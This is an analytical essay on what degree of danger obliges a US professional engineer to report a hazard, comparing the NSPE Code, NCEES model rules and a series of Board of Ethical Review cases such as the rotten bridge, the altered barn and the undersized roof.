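# What degree of danger obliges an engineer to report a hazard

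## The safety rule in the NSPE Code and the Board that interprets it

Professional engineers in the United States practice under rules of conduct that put public safety ahead of the wishes of clients and employers. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership organization, sets out one version in its Code of Ethics, and the state boards that license engineers enforce similar rules. Under either, an engineer who learns of a hazard may have a duty to report it, sometimes to a public official as well as the client.

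The NSPE Code does not set the danger threshold, the level of danger at which an engineer has a duty to tell someone about a hazard. An engineer who notices a sagging roof, for example, must decide whom to tell and how soon, though the roof may stand for another thirty years or collapse in the next heavy snow. The threshold lies somewhere between treating every sag as an emergency and waiting for certainty. The first approach would break confidences needlessly, and building officials would soon stop listening. The second would sometimes mean reporting the hazard only after the roof had collapsed.

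### What the Code requires

The current text of NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* is dated July 2019. That revision, which added a rule on treating people without discrimination, is the last in NSPE's list of amendments, and the magazine article *Evolution of the NSPE Code of Ethics* (NSPE, 2026) mentions no later change. Six of the Code's provisions are relevant to reporting a hazard. The section letters below follow NSPE's printed edition.

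| Section | What the engineer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| I.1 | "Hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" | Always |
| II.1.a | Notify "their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate" | When "engineers' judgment is overruled under circumstances that endanger life or property" |
| II.1.c | Keep "facts, data, or information" private unless the client or employer consents | Always, "except as authorized or required by law or this Code" |
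| II.1.f | Report "to appropriate professional bodies and, when relevant, also to public authorities" | On "having knowledge of any alleged violation of this Code" |
| II.4 | "Act for each employer or client as faithful agents or trustees" | Always |
| III.1.b | Warn the client or employer | On coming to "believe a project will not be successful" |

Section II.1.a comes closest to a reporting rule, and its test of danger is the phrase "endanger life or property." The phrase does not require the danger to be serious or imminent, and a threat to property alone is enough. Read literally, it covers a loose gutter above a parked car as well as an unsafe gymnasium roof above a school assembly.

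In another respect the clause is narrow, because it requires a report only once somebody has overruled the engineer's judgment. If an engineer advises a client that a sagging roof needs new columns and the client refuses to pay for them, II.1.a clearly applies. An engineer who merely drives past the same building has given no judgment that anyone could overrule, so II.1.a, read strictly, imposes no duty. Any duty in that case has to come from I.1, which has no conditions attached but doesn't specify what to do or whom to notify.

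These duties can conflict with the engineer's duties to the client. Section II.4 makes the engineer a faithful agent, and II.1.c forbids disclosure without consent, except where "this Code" requires it. If II.1.a requires the engineer to notify a building official, the exception applies and the Code does not contradict itself. Section III.4 separately bans disclosing confidential information about a client's business affairs or technical processes, and it contains no such exception. The natural way to reconcile the two bans is to read III.4 as subject to II.1.c and to the rule that safety is paramount, although the text does not say so.

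The exception covers only dangers that an engineer has a duty to report. If a danger is too slight to require a report, II.1.c still applies, and an engineer who goes to the building official violates it unless the law or another part of the Code authorizes the disclosure. The missing threshold matters because an engineer can violate the Code either by staying silent about a dangerous roof or by disclosing information about a safe one.

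Telling the client is much easier to justify. Section III.1.b calls for it whenever the engineer believes that a project will not succeed, a far lower threshold than danger to life, and it breaks no confidence. Section II.1.f does require reports to outsiders, but only of misconduct, whatever the danger, so it does not cover a roof that sags from age. Similarly, Section III.2.b requires an engineer to notify the proper authorities and withdraw when a client insists on plans that fail to meet engineering standards. The hard question is therefore about reporting outside the client relationship when the hazard itself is the only ground.

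### The Board of Ethical Review

NSPE set up its Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to examine hypothetical cases and give guidance, ten years before it adopted the Code in its modern form. In a typical opinion, the Board describes the situation of an "Engineer A" in a few paragraphs, asks whether the engineer acted ethically or what the engineer should do, and answers using the Code and earlier opinions. Case numbers give the year and the order, so Case 00-5 is the fifth case of 2000.

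The Board's opinions are advisory. At the start of its *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, NSPE warns that they are not legal advice, and that it keeps those from before 1980 for historic purposes only, because later changes to the Code or the law may have made them invalid. NSPE can also withdraw an opinion. In 1993, after the Federal Trade Commission challenged its limits on truthful advertising, it revoked two opinions that had treated aggressive advertising as a breach of the Code. The Code itself places only a modest obligation on engineers, with a note at its end making it "incumbent on members of NSPE to endeavor to live up to its provisions."

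One of the opinions NSPE publishes, about a barn roof, shows most clearly how the Board reasons about danger. Engineer A had designed and built a barn with horse stalls and later sold the property to Jones. Jones extended the barn and, in doing so, removed parts of the columns and footings that supported the roof. The town approved the changes and issued a certificate of occupancy. Engineer A heard about the extension and feared that the structure could collapse under severe snow. He spoke to the town supervisor, who agreed to look into it, but no action followed. The Board had to decide whether Engineer A had done enough.

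The Board first noted that it had considered the dilemma several times, that each situation depended on its facts, and that there was "no black and white standard" for such cases. It then discussed Case 00-5, which concerned a bridge 280 feet long and 30 feet above a stream. A local government engineer had closed the bridge after an inspector reported rotten piling. A public works director who was not an engineer later had a retired inspector, also not an engineer, look at the bridge, and it reopened with two extra supporting piles and a five-ton limit. Log trucks and tankers crossed it regularly, and the engineer could see it move. In that opinion the Board had relied on three older ones, Cases 89-7, 90-5 and 92-6, and had concluded that an engineer who gave way to public pressure or an employer in the face of "great dangers" would abandon the engineer's most fundamental responsibility.

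The Board wrote that the danger from the barn was "not nearly as imminent or widespread" as the danger from the bridge, and Engineer A held no public post with responsibility for the barn. The bridge had called for a "full-bore" campaign among officials, but for the barn the Board wanted Engineer A to notify the owner and the town supervisor in writing, and to go to county or state officials only if necessary.

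The Board reasons here much as common-law judges do, by comparing a new case with earlier ones. Anyone who accepts both opinions can rank the barn below the bridge, but can't derive a cut-off from them, because the Board defined neither "imminent" nor "widespread" and the two cases differ in several respects at once. For example, we can't tell from the comparison whether the Board would have asked for more if the barn's former owner had also been the town's building inspector. The Board's conclusion in the barn case is also a little inconsistent, since it found that Engineer A had fulfilled the ethical obligation by telling the supervisor, but added that Engineer A should also write to the new owner.

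The opinion is clearer about the gap in II.1.a. Nobody had hired Engineer A to judge the extension, so no client had overruled Engineer A's judgment, and the Board did not cite II.1.a. It cited the general duty to hold safety paramount and II.1.f, though it named no engineer whose violation II.1.f would cover. At least in this case, then, the Board was willing to derive a duty to notify from the paramount rule alone.

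### Rules that a licensing board can enforce

State licensing boards are responsible for disciplining engineers. In a 2024 talk to Oklahoma engineers, *A Comparison between the NSPE Code of Ethics and the Board Rules*, Bruce Pitts, an official of the state's licensing board, said that such boards decide who is qualified to practice and enforce the law against those who practice badly. Many of their rules resemble a common template from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards. On its *Publications* page, NCEES calls the template a set of guidelines, so it has force only where a board adopts it. UCLS's *Code of Conduct*, from a Utah surveyors' association, reproduces a conduct rule that incorporates the NCEES text by reference.

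Rule 240.15 A.3 of NCEES's *Model Rules* (2023) covers overruled judgment. Licensees must notify "their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate," the same people as in the NSPE Code. The duty arises "when their professional judgment is overruled" and, at the same time, "the health, safety, or welfare of the public is endangered." The rule refers to welfare instead of property and requires that the danger be to the public, but it again specifies no degree of danger. None of the thirteen motions from the council's drafting committee in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) would amend rule 240.15.

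Under the model's rule 240.15 C.4, an engineer must also make a reasonable effort to inform another licensee whose work seems to contain a material error that may affect public safety, unless the law forbids it. This duty applies even if no one has been overruled. If a licensed engineer had designed Jones's extension, the rule would have directed Engineer A to inform that engineer.

States word the rule differently. Kentucky's regulation, in the version on Justia (2024), applies when a licensee whose judgment has been rejected has "reason to believe the public health, safety, or welfare may be endangered." A reasonable belief and a possible danger are therefore enough, two points the NSPE Code doesn't address. The licensee must first notify the employer or client, and then the authorities only if the matter remains unresolved. The rule from North Carolina's licensing board, NCBELS's *21 NCAC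 56 .0701* (2023), sets no such order and also requires the engineer to inform the contractor, other affected parties and any appropriate regulatory agency. Neither state specifies how great the danger must be.

A charge under such a rule can lead to a hearing much like a trial. In the NCEES model, an investigative committee first looks for probable cause. The engineer then receives a notice of charges at least 30 days before the hearing, may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, and is protected by the rules of evidence for civil cases. At the hearing, the two sides can argue about how dangerous the roof was. The Board of Ethical Review does not have to decide that, because it works from a page of stated facts.

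### Imminence, magnitude, probability and evidential confidence

When the Board called the barn a less "imminent or widespread" danger than the bridge, it combined two measures of danger, how soon the harm could come and how many people it could reach. It helps to separate four such measures, because a roof can rate high on one and low on another.

Imminence is how soon the harm may come. A roof that will fail only under deep snow poses no imminent danger in June, but it does on the evening before a blizzard, even though the roof itself hasn't changed. By then, other people have less time to act. The owner, who had all summer to put the columns back, has only a few hours to move the horses.

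Magnitude is how severe the harm would be and how many people it would affect. A sagging span over a school gymnasium endangers more people than the same span over four horses and an occasional visitor. Engineers sometimes set numerical thresholds for magnitude. In 2026, an NCEES task force proposed defining a "significant structure" as one that poses "a substantial hazard to human life in the event of its failure," and its list includes places of public assembly for more than 300 people and schools for more than 250. The definition is meant for states that want to reserve some work for structural engineers and has nothing to do with reporting hazards.

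Probability is how likely the harm is within a stated period, and the period is essential. A roof with a constant 2 percent chance of collapse each year will probably survive this winter, but its chance of collapsing within thirty years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. Engineers are used to stating the period. The same NCEES proposal, for example, refers to wind speeds with about a 3 percent probability of exceedance in 50 years, or roughly one chance in 1,600 each year.

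Evidential confidence is how well founded the engineer's own belief about the hazard is. People confuse it with probability, but an example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose an engineer sees from the road that Jones has removed columns from the barn. If the builder put in a steel beam that can't be seen from outside, the chance of collapse this winter is 1 in 1,000. If not, it is 1 in 5. An engineer who thinks the two equally likely should put the overall chance at about 1 in 10. A second engineer has been inside, measured the members, calculated the loads, and also arrived at 1 in 10. Ten minutes in the barn would move the first engineer's estimate down to almost nothing or up to 1 in 5, but would hardly change the second engineer's. The first engineer can easily ask Jones about the beam before alarming anyone.

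The Code's wording on this last factor varies from section to section. An engineer must have "knowledge" of an alleged violation under II.1.f but need only "believe" that a project will fail under III.1.b. The difference has mattered to NSPE before. In 1965 its directors replaced "If he has knowledge" with "If he believes" in a section on criticism of other engineers' work. Section II.1.a has neither word. It refers to circumstances that endanger life or property as though the engineer could see that they do, and it gives no guidance to an engineer who has only looked at the roof from the road.

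## Which harms count, and how many people they threaten

Before judging how serious a harm is, an engineer has to know which kinds of harm count. The harm could be wasted public money, a cheated supplier, or a truck falling through a rotten bridge into a stream. Section II.1.a refers to "life or property," but in practice the Board has looked mainly for danger to people's health and safety, and has asked less of engineers who find waste.

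### Waste, lawbreaking and danger

NSPE's Board considered waste in Case 82-5. Engineer A reviewed subcontractors' plans for a large company with defense contracts. He told management that one subcontractor's design would cost too much and cause delays, and he wanted it redone. Management disagreed, put a critical memorandum in his file and placed him on three months' probation. He kept pressing and asked for an ethical review of his own conduct.

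Nobody alleged a danger to health or safety, so the Board could have dismissed the case. It thought that approach too narrow, because large public expenditures relate to the public's "welfare," which the Code also protects. It found that Engineer A had an ethical right, as a matter of "personal conscience," to report his concerns to the proper authority, but no obligation.

The Board wrote that the Code requires a report only when circumstances endanger the public's health, safety and welfare. If wasting public money harms welfare, the duty to report seems to follow. To find that Engineer A had a right to report but no duty, the Board needed a broad meaning of welfare for the right and a narrower one for the duty, but it never defined the narrower one.

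Case 88-6, NSPE's *Whistleblowing*, involved a physical danger. Engineer A was a city's public works director and the only licensed engineer in a responsible position there. During the canning season, which overlapped with the rains, food plants poured vegetable waste into the sewers. She warned the city administrator that the disposal plant did not have enough capacity, and he replied that "we will face the problem when it comes." After she spoke privately to council members, he put a technician in charge of the sewage system, placed her on probation and threatened to fire her. That winter, heavy storms brought the waste ponds close to overflowing into the local river. State law required a report to the state's water pollution authority.

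The Board held that an engineer has an obligation, "not merely" a right, to report a danger to public safety. Telling the administrator and the council did not meet that obligation, because they had ignored the problem, and the engineer should have gone to state officials. The Board found it hard to say exactly when she should have done so, but suggested the point at which she was reasonably certain that the city would do nothing and judged that "a probable danger" existed.

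The two cases differ in more than physical danger. A state law already required the report in 88-6, and the Board said that the duty was "particularly clear" for a public servant. The Board also assumed that part of the danger existed. It wrote of contamination of the water supply, but the stated facts include only a river, with no indication that anyone drinks from it.

In Case 97-12, an engineer at a bridge design firm called a publicized hotline to report that the firm was running design software on more workstations than its license allowed. The Board found no danger to the public, "direct or indirect," and held that he had acted unethically by calling before raising the matter with his employer. Critics objected that engineers might take this as permission to tolerate lawbreaking, so the Board restated its position two years later in Case 99-13, NSPE's *Copyright*. It still considered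 the call unethical, but held that if the engineer could not resolve the matter inside the firm, he was obliged to report it to the software vendor.

An engineer can therefore have a duty to tell an outsider about a wrong that endangers nobody. This is odd given 82-5, because it means an engineer must tell a vendor about unpaid license fees but may choose whether to report that taxpayers may be overpaying for weapons. The most likely explanation is that the software firm was acting dishonestly, whereas the defense contractor and its engineer only disagreed about a subcontractor's work. If so, the duty in the software case comes from the Code's rules on honesty and doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

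NSPE's Board later considered a fraud that might also have endangered the public. A company bought silicon wafers and made them into chips to sell. A supervisor ordered an engineer to alter the agreed test so that the wafers looked worse than they were, which lowered the price the company paid. The Board considered whether the public was at risk, since chips go into medical equipment and energy facilities. But the altered test made good wafers look bad, so customers were presumably getting better chips than the results suggested, and the Board could not tell whether there was any danger. It advised the engineer to go to the company's officers and directors. If they did nothing, it would be "appropriate and ethical" to tell the supplier, wording that permits disclosure but does not require it. Had the test made bad wafers look good, faulty chips could have ended up in hospital equipment, and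 the case would have been much closer to 88-6.

### A legal limit as a stand-in for danger

Engineers can rarely count the people whom polluted water will make ill. NSPE's *Public Welfare* opinion on water pollution, Case 76-4, relied on the law instead. A state authority had told the XYZ Corporation to apply for a permit to discharge waste and had given it a minimum standard to meet. XYZ hired an engineer, Doe, to help show that the water would still meet the standard. Doe concluded that it would not, and that correcting the problem would be very costly. XYZ paid him in full, ended his contract and told him not to write a report. Doe later learned that the company had presented data at a public hearing to show that its discharge complied.

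The Board held that Doe had to report his findings to the authority. It "presumed" that a failure to meet the legal minimum was detrimental to public health and safety, so Doe did not have to show that anybody would fall ill. The opinion predates 1980, so NSPE keeps it only for historic purposes, and the Code sections it relied on no longer exist. One of them required engineers to notify the proper authority of "any observed conditions which endanger public safety and health." Unlike today's II.1.a, that section applied even if nobody had overruled the engineer, so it would have covered an engineer who noticed a sagging roof while driving past.

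The presumption is convenient because Doe, as far as we know, was not a toxicologist, and the authority that enforced the standard could judge how much the breach mattered. But a legal limit can be set far below the level that causes harm. Suppose a pollutant starts to harm people at 100 units and the state, to be safe, sets the limit at 10. The presumption then treats a discharge that brings the river to 11 units, which breaks the law but hurts nobody, the same as one that brings it to 200, which does harm people.

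Besides the presumption, the Board relied on XYZ's order not to write a report and XYZ's testimony at the hearing when it concluded that Doe's silence would be unprofessional. Without those facts, the case that Doe had a duty to go to the authority would be much weaker. If XYZ had exceeded the limit by one unit, admitted it and started to fix the plant, it's hard to see why Doe should have gone to the authority without XYZ's knowledge.

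In Case 16-1, NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare*, the Board did not require an engineer to tell a regulator that equipment had failed to meet state standards. A company's new water-testing equipment had passed the company's tests but failed to meet the standards when an independent laboratory tested it. A supervisor who was not an engineer asked Engineer A to tell the regulator that the equipment was on track to comply. The Board wanted Engineer A to agree on an honest plan with the supervisor before meeting the regulator, and to go to the supervisor's boss if that failed. It favored this approach partly because doing so kept the company's confidences. Bad testing equipment could let unsafe water through on many public projects, so the possible harm was hardly smaller than in Doe's case. One difference is that XYZ had already presented its data to the authority, while the equipment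 maker had not yet made its claim.

An outdated limit is more worrying, because an engineer may take compliance as proof of safety. The Board avoided that mistake in 76-4, where it presumed only that a breach was harmful. In Case 96-4, NSPE's *Software Design Testing* (1996), an engineer had tested software for nuclear, air-quality and water-quality facilities and found it safe under existing standards, but knew that it might fail draft standards due out soon. More tests would delay the product by at least six months and raise utility rates in the meantime. The Board held that the engineer must explain the need for more testing and recommend it to the company, and that the delay and higher rates should not affect the recommendation. The engineer therefore still had a duty after the software met the current standard, but only to inform the employer. The Board did not discuss what should happen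 if the employer refused.

A design does not become weaker when the standard for it becomes stricter. In a case reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, an engineer agreed to let some buildings meet a city's older requirements instead of its new, stricter ones if the city hired inspectors, whom the engineer thought it desperately needed. The Board rejected the bargain in Case 98-5 because, as NSPE later summarized it, "righting a wrong with another wrong" raised the risk of grave damage to public health and safety. If the new rules reflected better knowledge of how buildings fail, they were evidence of a danger that already existed. If they reflected only a greater dislike of risk, the danger was as small as before. An engineer who knows why a limit was set can judge the danger better than one who relies on the presumption that breaking a standard is dangerous.

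### The bridge, the barn and the scaffolding

NSPE's *Public Welfare* opinion on a rotten bridge, Case 00-5, has become the Board's usual example of a great danger. The state built the bridge in the 1950s, with a concrete deck on wooden piles, and later gave it to the county. On a Friday afternoon in June 2000, Engineer A had barricades up within an hour of the inspector's warning about the piles, and residents faced a ten-mile detour. By Monday, someone had thrown the barricades into the river and the "Bridge Closed" sign into the trees.

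Engineer A installed stronger barricades. Newspapers printed photographs of piles that did not reach the ground, and a consulting firm reported that seven of them needed replacing. Within three weeks Engineer A had authorization for a new bridge, although state and federal departments still had to finish their reviews before releasing the money. Residents held a rally and presented a petition with about 200 signatures, asking the County Commission to reopen the bridge to limited traffic. Engineer A explained the damage, and the commissioners refused the request.

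The public works director then reopened the bridge anyway, with the two extra piles and the five-ton limit. Nobody inspected it afterward. Engineer A found its movement "frightening." Log trucks and tankers weighing far more than five tons used the bridge, while school buses took another route.

In its conclusion, the Board told Engineer A to go to the supervisor at once and press for strict enforcement of the limit. If that didn't work, Engineer A should contact:

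- state or federal transportation officials
- the state engineering licensing board
- the director of public works
- the county commissioners
- other state officials and any other appropriate authority

The Board called for more urgent action in its discussion than in its conclusion. In the discussion, it wanted Engineer A to contact outside authorities immediately, without trying the supervisor first, and it included the county prosecutors, whom the conclusion leaves out. It also wanted Engineer A to ask the consulting firm whether the extra piles and the weight limit would work, and to find out whether the retired inspector had practiced engineering without a license.

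NSPE's Board called two dangers "not nearly as imminent or widespread" as the bridge. The first was the altered barn in Case 07-10. The second was in Case 12-11, which involved a contractor repairing the ramps of a state parkway. Engineer A's supervisor had asked him to design scaffolding for a ramp with little clearance. Trucks were banned from the parkway, but Engineer A had seen them there on his way to work and feared that one passing the scaffolding could endanger the workers. The Board required him to tell his supervisor immediately. It thought that state transportation officials, and perhaps the police, would probably need to know too, but left it to the supervisor or someone else at the company to tell them.

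In 12-11, the Board repeated its comparison from the barn case almost word for word, and did not estimate how many people worked on the ramp or drove past it. The Board also overlooked a more important difference. The scaffolding didn't exist yet, and Engineer A was designing it, so he could make room for trucks. The bridge engineer had no such control over a bridge already open to traffic.

"Widespread" could refer to the number of people who would be hurt in one collapse or to the number exposed over time. One collapse might hurt about as many people at the bridge as at the barn, since a log truck might carry only its driver and the school buses had stopped using the bridge. But the bridge exposes far more people over time, because anyone driving on that road might cross it, while few people have reason to enter a stranger's barn.

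Suppose that 300 vehicles a day cross the 280-foot bridge one at a time at 30 miles an hour. Each takes a little over six seconds, so someone is on the bridge for about half an hour a day. The barn's owner might easily spend an hour a day with the horses. If both structures failed at random moments, the barn would be more likely to have someone inside. But a weak bridge tends to fail under the weight of a truck, when at least the driver is on it, while snow can bring down a barn roof at night, when only the horses are inside.

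### Numbers or the engineer's job

The bridge engineer was also responsible for the bridge as part of a local government job. In 07-10, the Board gave this as a separate reason for demanding more in the bridge case, since the duty to act came from public employment as well as from the profession. In 2000, the Board had rested the duty on the "great dangers" alone. Because the bridge case involved both a greater danger and a public job, we can't tell from comparing it with the barn case which mattered more.

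In Case 17-3, NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare* (2017), an insurance company hired Engineer A to examine a beam that an arsonist had burned in an unfinished house. The fire had only slightly charred the beam, but Engineer A calculated that it had been far too weak from the start. Other houses in the subdivision had the same design. Engineer A reported this to the insurer and then asked the state licensing board what more to do. The board replied that the written report was enough.

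The Board of Ethical Review disagreed. It placed the case "somewhere between" the bridge and the barn. The threat was not imminent, but the defect could affect several other homeowners, so Engineer A also had to contact building officials, the homeowners and their community association. Engineer A held no public post, so the duty increased because of the number of people at risk, not because of the engineer's job. Some of the increase was practical, though, because more families were living under suspect beams and the insurer had no obvious reason to warn them.

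A smaller danger can still require a report to an outside authority. In Case 19-10, NSPE's Board considered a private engineer who found a single building with a sagging roof and leaning walls while investigating a fire. The engineer did not think collapse was imminent. He told the client, recommended bracing and called a county building official, who never called back. The Board wanted him to write to the official's supervisor, the fire marshal or another agency with jurisdiction.

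In Case 20-04, NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare* (2020), two engineers with different jobs faced the same danger, which makes it the closest to a controlled comparison. A public water commission wanted to switch to river water before improving its treatment, which could cause old pipes to leach lead into the supply at levels above drinking-water standards. The commission's chief engineer and an outside consultant both advised delay, but the commission overruled them. The Board found that each engineer had an independent duty to report in writing to the state regulator, whatever the commission wanted.

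| Case | Who was at risk | The engineer's position | Whom the engineer had to tell outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00-5 | Anyone crossing the bridge | Local government engineer | Several state, county or federal bodies, if the supervisor did not act |
| 07-10 | Anyone in one barn | Former owner and designer | The new owner and the town supervisor |
| 12-11 | Workers on one ramp, and others | Contractor's employee | Nobody directly |
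| 17-3 | Several households | Insurer's investigator | Building officials, homeowners and their association |
| 19-10 | Anyone in one building | Client's fire investigator | An agency with jurisdiction |
| 20-04 | A water system's customers | Its chief engineer and a consultant | The state regulator |

These cases suggest that the number of people at risk matters more than whether the engineer is a public employee, but that an engineer can have a duty to report outside the employer or client even when neither condition is met. One unsafe building is enough. When more people are at risk, the engineer mostly just has to notify more parties. In NSPE's *Bridge Safety After Earthquake* (2025), the Board confirmed that the bridge case also applies to private engineers by extending it to a consultant whose contract had already ended.

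Public employment probably matters for a narrower reason. In the sewage case, the Board found it incredible that a city engineer would not know to go to the state. A public works director also has fewer excuses for leaving the problem to somebody else. But private engineers can have that kind of responsibility too, and it mattered in another case before NSPE's Board. A company that built coal-processing facilities had listed Engineer A with the state as its "engineer-in-charge," but managers without engineering degrees were changing his structural designs without telling him. The Board held that he was accountable for the designs and had to take all necessary steps inside the company, then go to local, state and federal officials if those steps failed.

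### People who have accepted the risk

About 200 people asked the county to reopen the rotten bridge, and many of them presumably meant to drive across it. The Board warned engineers against giving way to public pressure, and it gave no weight to these people's preference for the risk over a ten-mile detour. We might see that preference as a reason to give their lives less weight in the engineer's decision.

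The facts support the Board, even if adults may take their own risks. The residents asked for limited traffic but got log trucks on a bridge that nobody had inspected since its repair. They also could not consent for other people, such as a tanker driver from another county or a child in a resident's car, neither of whom had signed anything.

The workers on the parkway ramp are a harder case. Construction workers accept some danger as part of the job, and the Board asked less of the engineer there than at the bridge. But it never suggested that workers matter less than passing drivers. Its remedies, including closing the affected exits and designing the scaffolding for trucks, were meant to protect both. The workers also may not have agreed to this danger. A worker who knew that trucks were banned from the parkway had no reason to expect one beside the scaffolding, and Engineer A knew only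 from his commute that trucks were using the road.

People accept a risk only if they know about it, can refuse it and bear it themselves. None of these cases clearly meets all three conditions, though the barn case could if some facts were added. Suppose Engineer A warns Jones in writing, and Jones replies that he understands, never lets anyone else inside and would rather keep the barn as it is. The danger to strangers is then close to nothing, and reporting him to the town looks much less like a duty. The Board's advice in 07-10 makes no exception for such an owner. Under that advice, Engineer A would still press the town supervisor and eventually go to county or state building officials.

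## How soon the harm must be expected

The Board often asks less of an engineer because a threat is not imminent, but in those opinions it doesn't say how soon a harm must be expected to count as imminent. The dangers range from an apartment building whose tenants were at risk every night to a technical flaw that might one day bring down other structures.

### From an unsafe apartment building to a sealed report

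Case 90-5, which concerns an apartment building, is the most urgent of the cases. Tenants had sued the owner to make him repair many defects, and the owner's attorney hired an engineer to inspect the building and testify for the owner. The engineer found serious structural defects that the suit had not mentioned and believed they were an immediate threat to the tenants. The engineer told the attorney, who replied that the finding was part of the lawsuit and had to stay confidential, and the engineer kept quiet.

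The Board held that this was unethical. NSPE later summarized the ruling in its rotten-bridge opinion, writing that any legal duty of confidentiality "was superseded by the immediate and imminent danger" to the tenants. The Board accepted, though, that it might weigh confidentiality against danger differently in other circumstances. NSPE added in a more recent opinion, about a sprinkler system, that the engineer had to notify both the tenants and the public authorities. It also rejected the attorney's excuse, because the tenants had not complained about safety. Waiting would have been hard to defend, since the tenants did not know about the defects and the owner's attorney had chosen to hide them.

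The leaning building from the fire investigation (Case 19-10, from 2019) was less urgent in Engineer A's opinion. The engineer thought recent alterations had left the walls without enough sideways support, although the county had issued a certificate of occupancy after the work. In NSPE's *Public Health and Safety*, the engineer believes that collapse is a danger, "although not imminent."

The Board still required a written report to another official or agency. It isn't obvious why the engineer thought collapse was not imminent. A roof that already sags may collapse without a storm, and the engineer was worried enough to recommend bracing. Perhaps the engineer meant only that nothing suggested the roof would fall that week.

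In NSPE's *Public Health and Safety* opinion on warranty inspections, Case 07-3, a warranty company hired Engineer A to look into an owner's complaint about the mechanical and electrical systems of a manufactured building. The plans showed that the manufacturer's engineer had designed the roof for a load of 40 pounds per square foot. The local code had required 80 since 2000 because of snow, but an official approved the plans in 2002 anyway. With winter a few months away, Engineer A told the warranty company and the manufacturer about the roof, but neither thought anything needed to be done.

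The Board held that Engineer A could first give the manufacturer a chance to contact the local code authorities. If the manufacturer did not do so within "a reasonable period of time," Engineer A should contact those authorities personally and then, if necessary, go to state building officials. The Board reasoned that public safety overrides other duties only "in most cases," because it could conceive of cases where the risk was "somewhat marginal or remote."

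The Board did not say that this roof was one of them. It thought the risk might be significant but was not immediate, which left time to try the manufacturer again. "Remote" can mean either far off or unlikely, and the Board never said which it meant. The difference matters for a roof designed for half the required load. Designers leave a margin, so the roof would probably hold somewhat more than 40 pounds, but it could not be relied on to hold 80. Collapse was months away at the earliest, but might be quite likely once enough snow fell.

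NSPE had considered a similar danger four years earlier, in Case 03-3. A homeowner suspected a problem with the roof framing of a private house and hired Engineer C to inspect it. After a cursory visual inspection, the engineer concluded that past work on the shingles had made the roof too heavy for its frame. Engineer C advised repairing it immediately, and certainly before the next snowstorm, because any significant extra load would probably make the roof fail, which could kill someone. The engineer also offered to design the repairs for a fee. The owner declined and, through an attorney, told the engineer to "have no further involvement." Several weeks later, Engineer C saw that nobody had repaired the roof.

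The Board held that Engineer C had to act, but did not have to report the roof to public authorities immediately. It suggested explaining the danger to the attorney, and perhaps proposing a second opinion from an independent consultant. One reason was that only the owner might be at risk, although the Board acknowledged that relatives, guests and firefighters could be inside too. Another was that Engineer C had only inspected the house, unlike the engineer in Case 98-9, whose own design error had endangered a large office building. The Board also thought the threat did not appear imminent.

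The least urgent danger was that other, unidentified structures might fail. In NSPE's *Confidentiality* (2014), Case 13-9, Engineer A investigated a recent structural failure for an attorney's client and signed an agreement not to disclose conclusions about the cause without the client's consent. The attorney soon negotiated a settlement that permanently sealed all investigative reports. Engineer A believed that the investigation had uncovered a significant technical problem and that describing it in the technical literature could prevent other failures.

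The Board called this belief "prospective and speculative." It said Engineer A should explain the duty to the community to the attorney and the client, and then look for a way to publish, such as a paper that left out facts that would compromise the settlement. The Board admitted that this might be difficult if readers needed those facts to understand the problem. If the client refused and Engineer A was convinced that there was an "imminent or urgent threat," the Board said Engineer A should notify the appropriate authorities. It also advised engineers to avoid such conflicts by negotiating contracts that recognize their duty to report safety violations.

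### Pace, order and confidentiality

In most cases, imminence affects only how fast the engineer must act and whom to tell first. NSPE compared two such cases in its 2025 opinion on a bridge after an earthquake. In the older one, Case 04-8, an environmental engineer drove past a client's land and saw that the client had filled more than half an acre of wetland without permission. The Board described this risk as "serious, but not immediate," so the engineer should have contacted the client, explained how to correct the violation, and gone to the authorities only if the client did nothing.

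The bridge required a faster response. A state agency hired Engineer V to make a quick visual assessment, then reopened it without announcing the weight limit Engineer V had recommended. Engineer V knew that hidden damage could make the bridge collapse, especially in an aftershock. The Board held that Engineer V should have notified all the relevant authorities immediately. The wetland engineer might eventually have to contact officials too, but only after giving the client time to cooperate.

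The lack of imminent harm mattered even less in the case of the undersized beam, where NSPE still wanted the engineer to warn officials and homeowners.

Imminence played a larger part in 13-9, where it helped to decide whether the engineer could break a confidence at all. The Board was "not willing to go as far" as it had in 76-4, the water-pollution case, where public safety overrode the client's wish for silence. Its main reason was that 13-9 involved no immediate or imminent danger.

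The reason the Board gave in 13-9 for keeping a secret comes from 07-3, which does not really support it. The passage in 07-3 is about which step Engineer A should take first. The Board noted there that the building plans were public records, so Engineer A had no confidentiality to breach.

Earlier rulings, by contrast, suggest that the danger need not be immediate. In Case 76-4, the Board did not ask how soon the polluted water would harm anybody. In Case 89-7, the owner of an apartment building told an engineer in confidence about electrical and mechanical defects that could injure the occupants. The Board required the engineer to report them to the public authorities, and NSPE's summary of the case in the warranty opinion mentions no finding that the danger was immediate.

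"Speculative" is a better reason for the ruling in 13-9 than "prospective," because every warning is about the future. Engineer A had studied one failure and believed that others might follow, but the Board could not tell from the facts how hazardous the problem was. Engineer A also had no particular occupants to warn. In 76-4, by contrast, Doe knew which plant was discharging the waste, which water it would pollute and what standard it would break.

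### The next snowstorm

The ruling in 03-3 is the hardest to accept. Engineer C had predicted that the next significant snow would probably bring down the roof and could kill people, yet the Board wrote that there did not appear to be "an imminent threat or a threat." The words "or a threat" can't be right, since the Board had just listed several groups of people who might be at risk in the house.

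The Board has not always treated an uncertain event as a reason for delay. In the 2025 bridge case, nobody knew when an aftershock might hit, but the Board still required immediate notice. The ruling on the sprinkler system is even harder to reconcile with 03-3. An engineer hired to design a homeowner's retaining wall noticed that the builder had run the sprinkler pipes through an unheated garage. The sprinklers' failure could cause a death only if the pipes froze and a fire then broke out. NSPE nevertheless concluded that an engineer who expected frozen pipes to disable the system could reasonably see "an imminent risk."

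A snowstorm would have been enough to make the roof in Engineer C's case fail. The two rulings' requirements do not conflict, because the sprinkler engineer only had to tell the homeowner, and Engineer C had already done that. But "imminent" must have a different meaning in each ruling.

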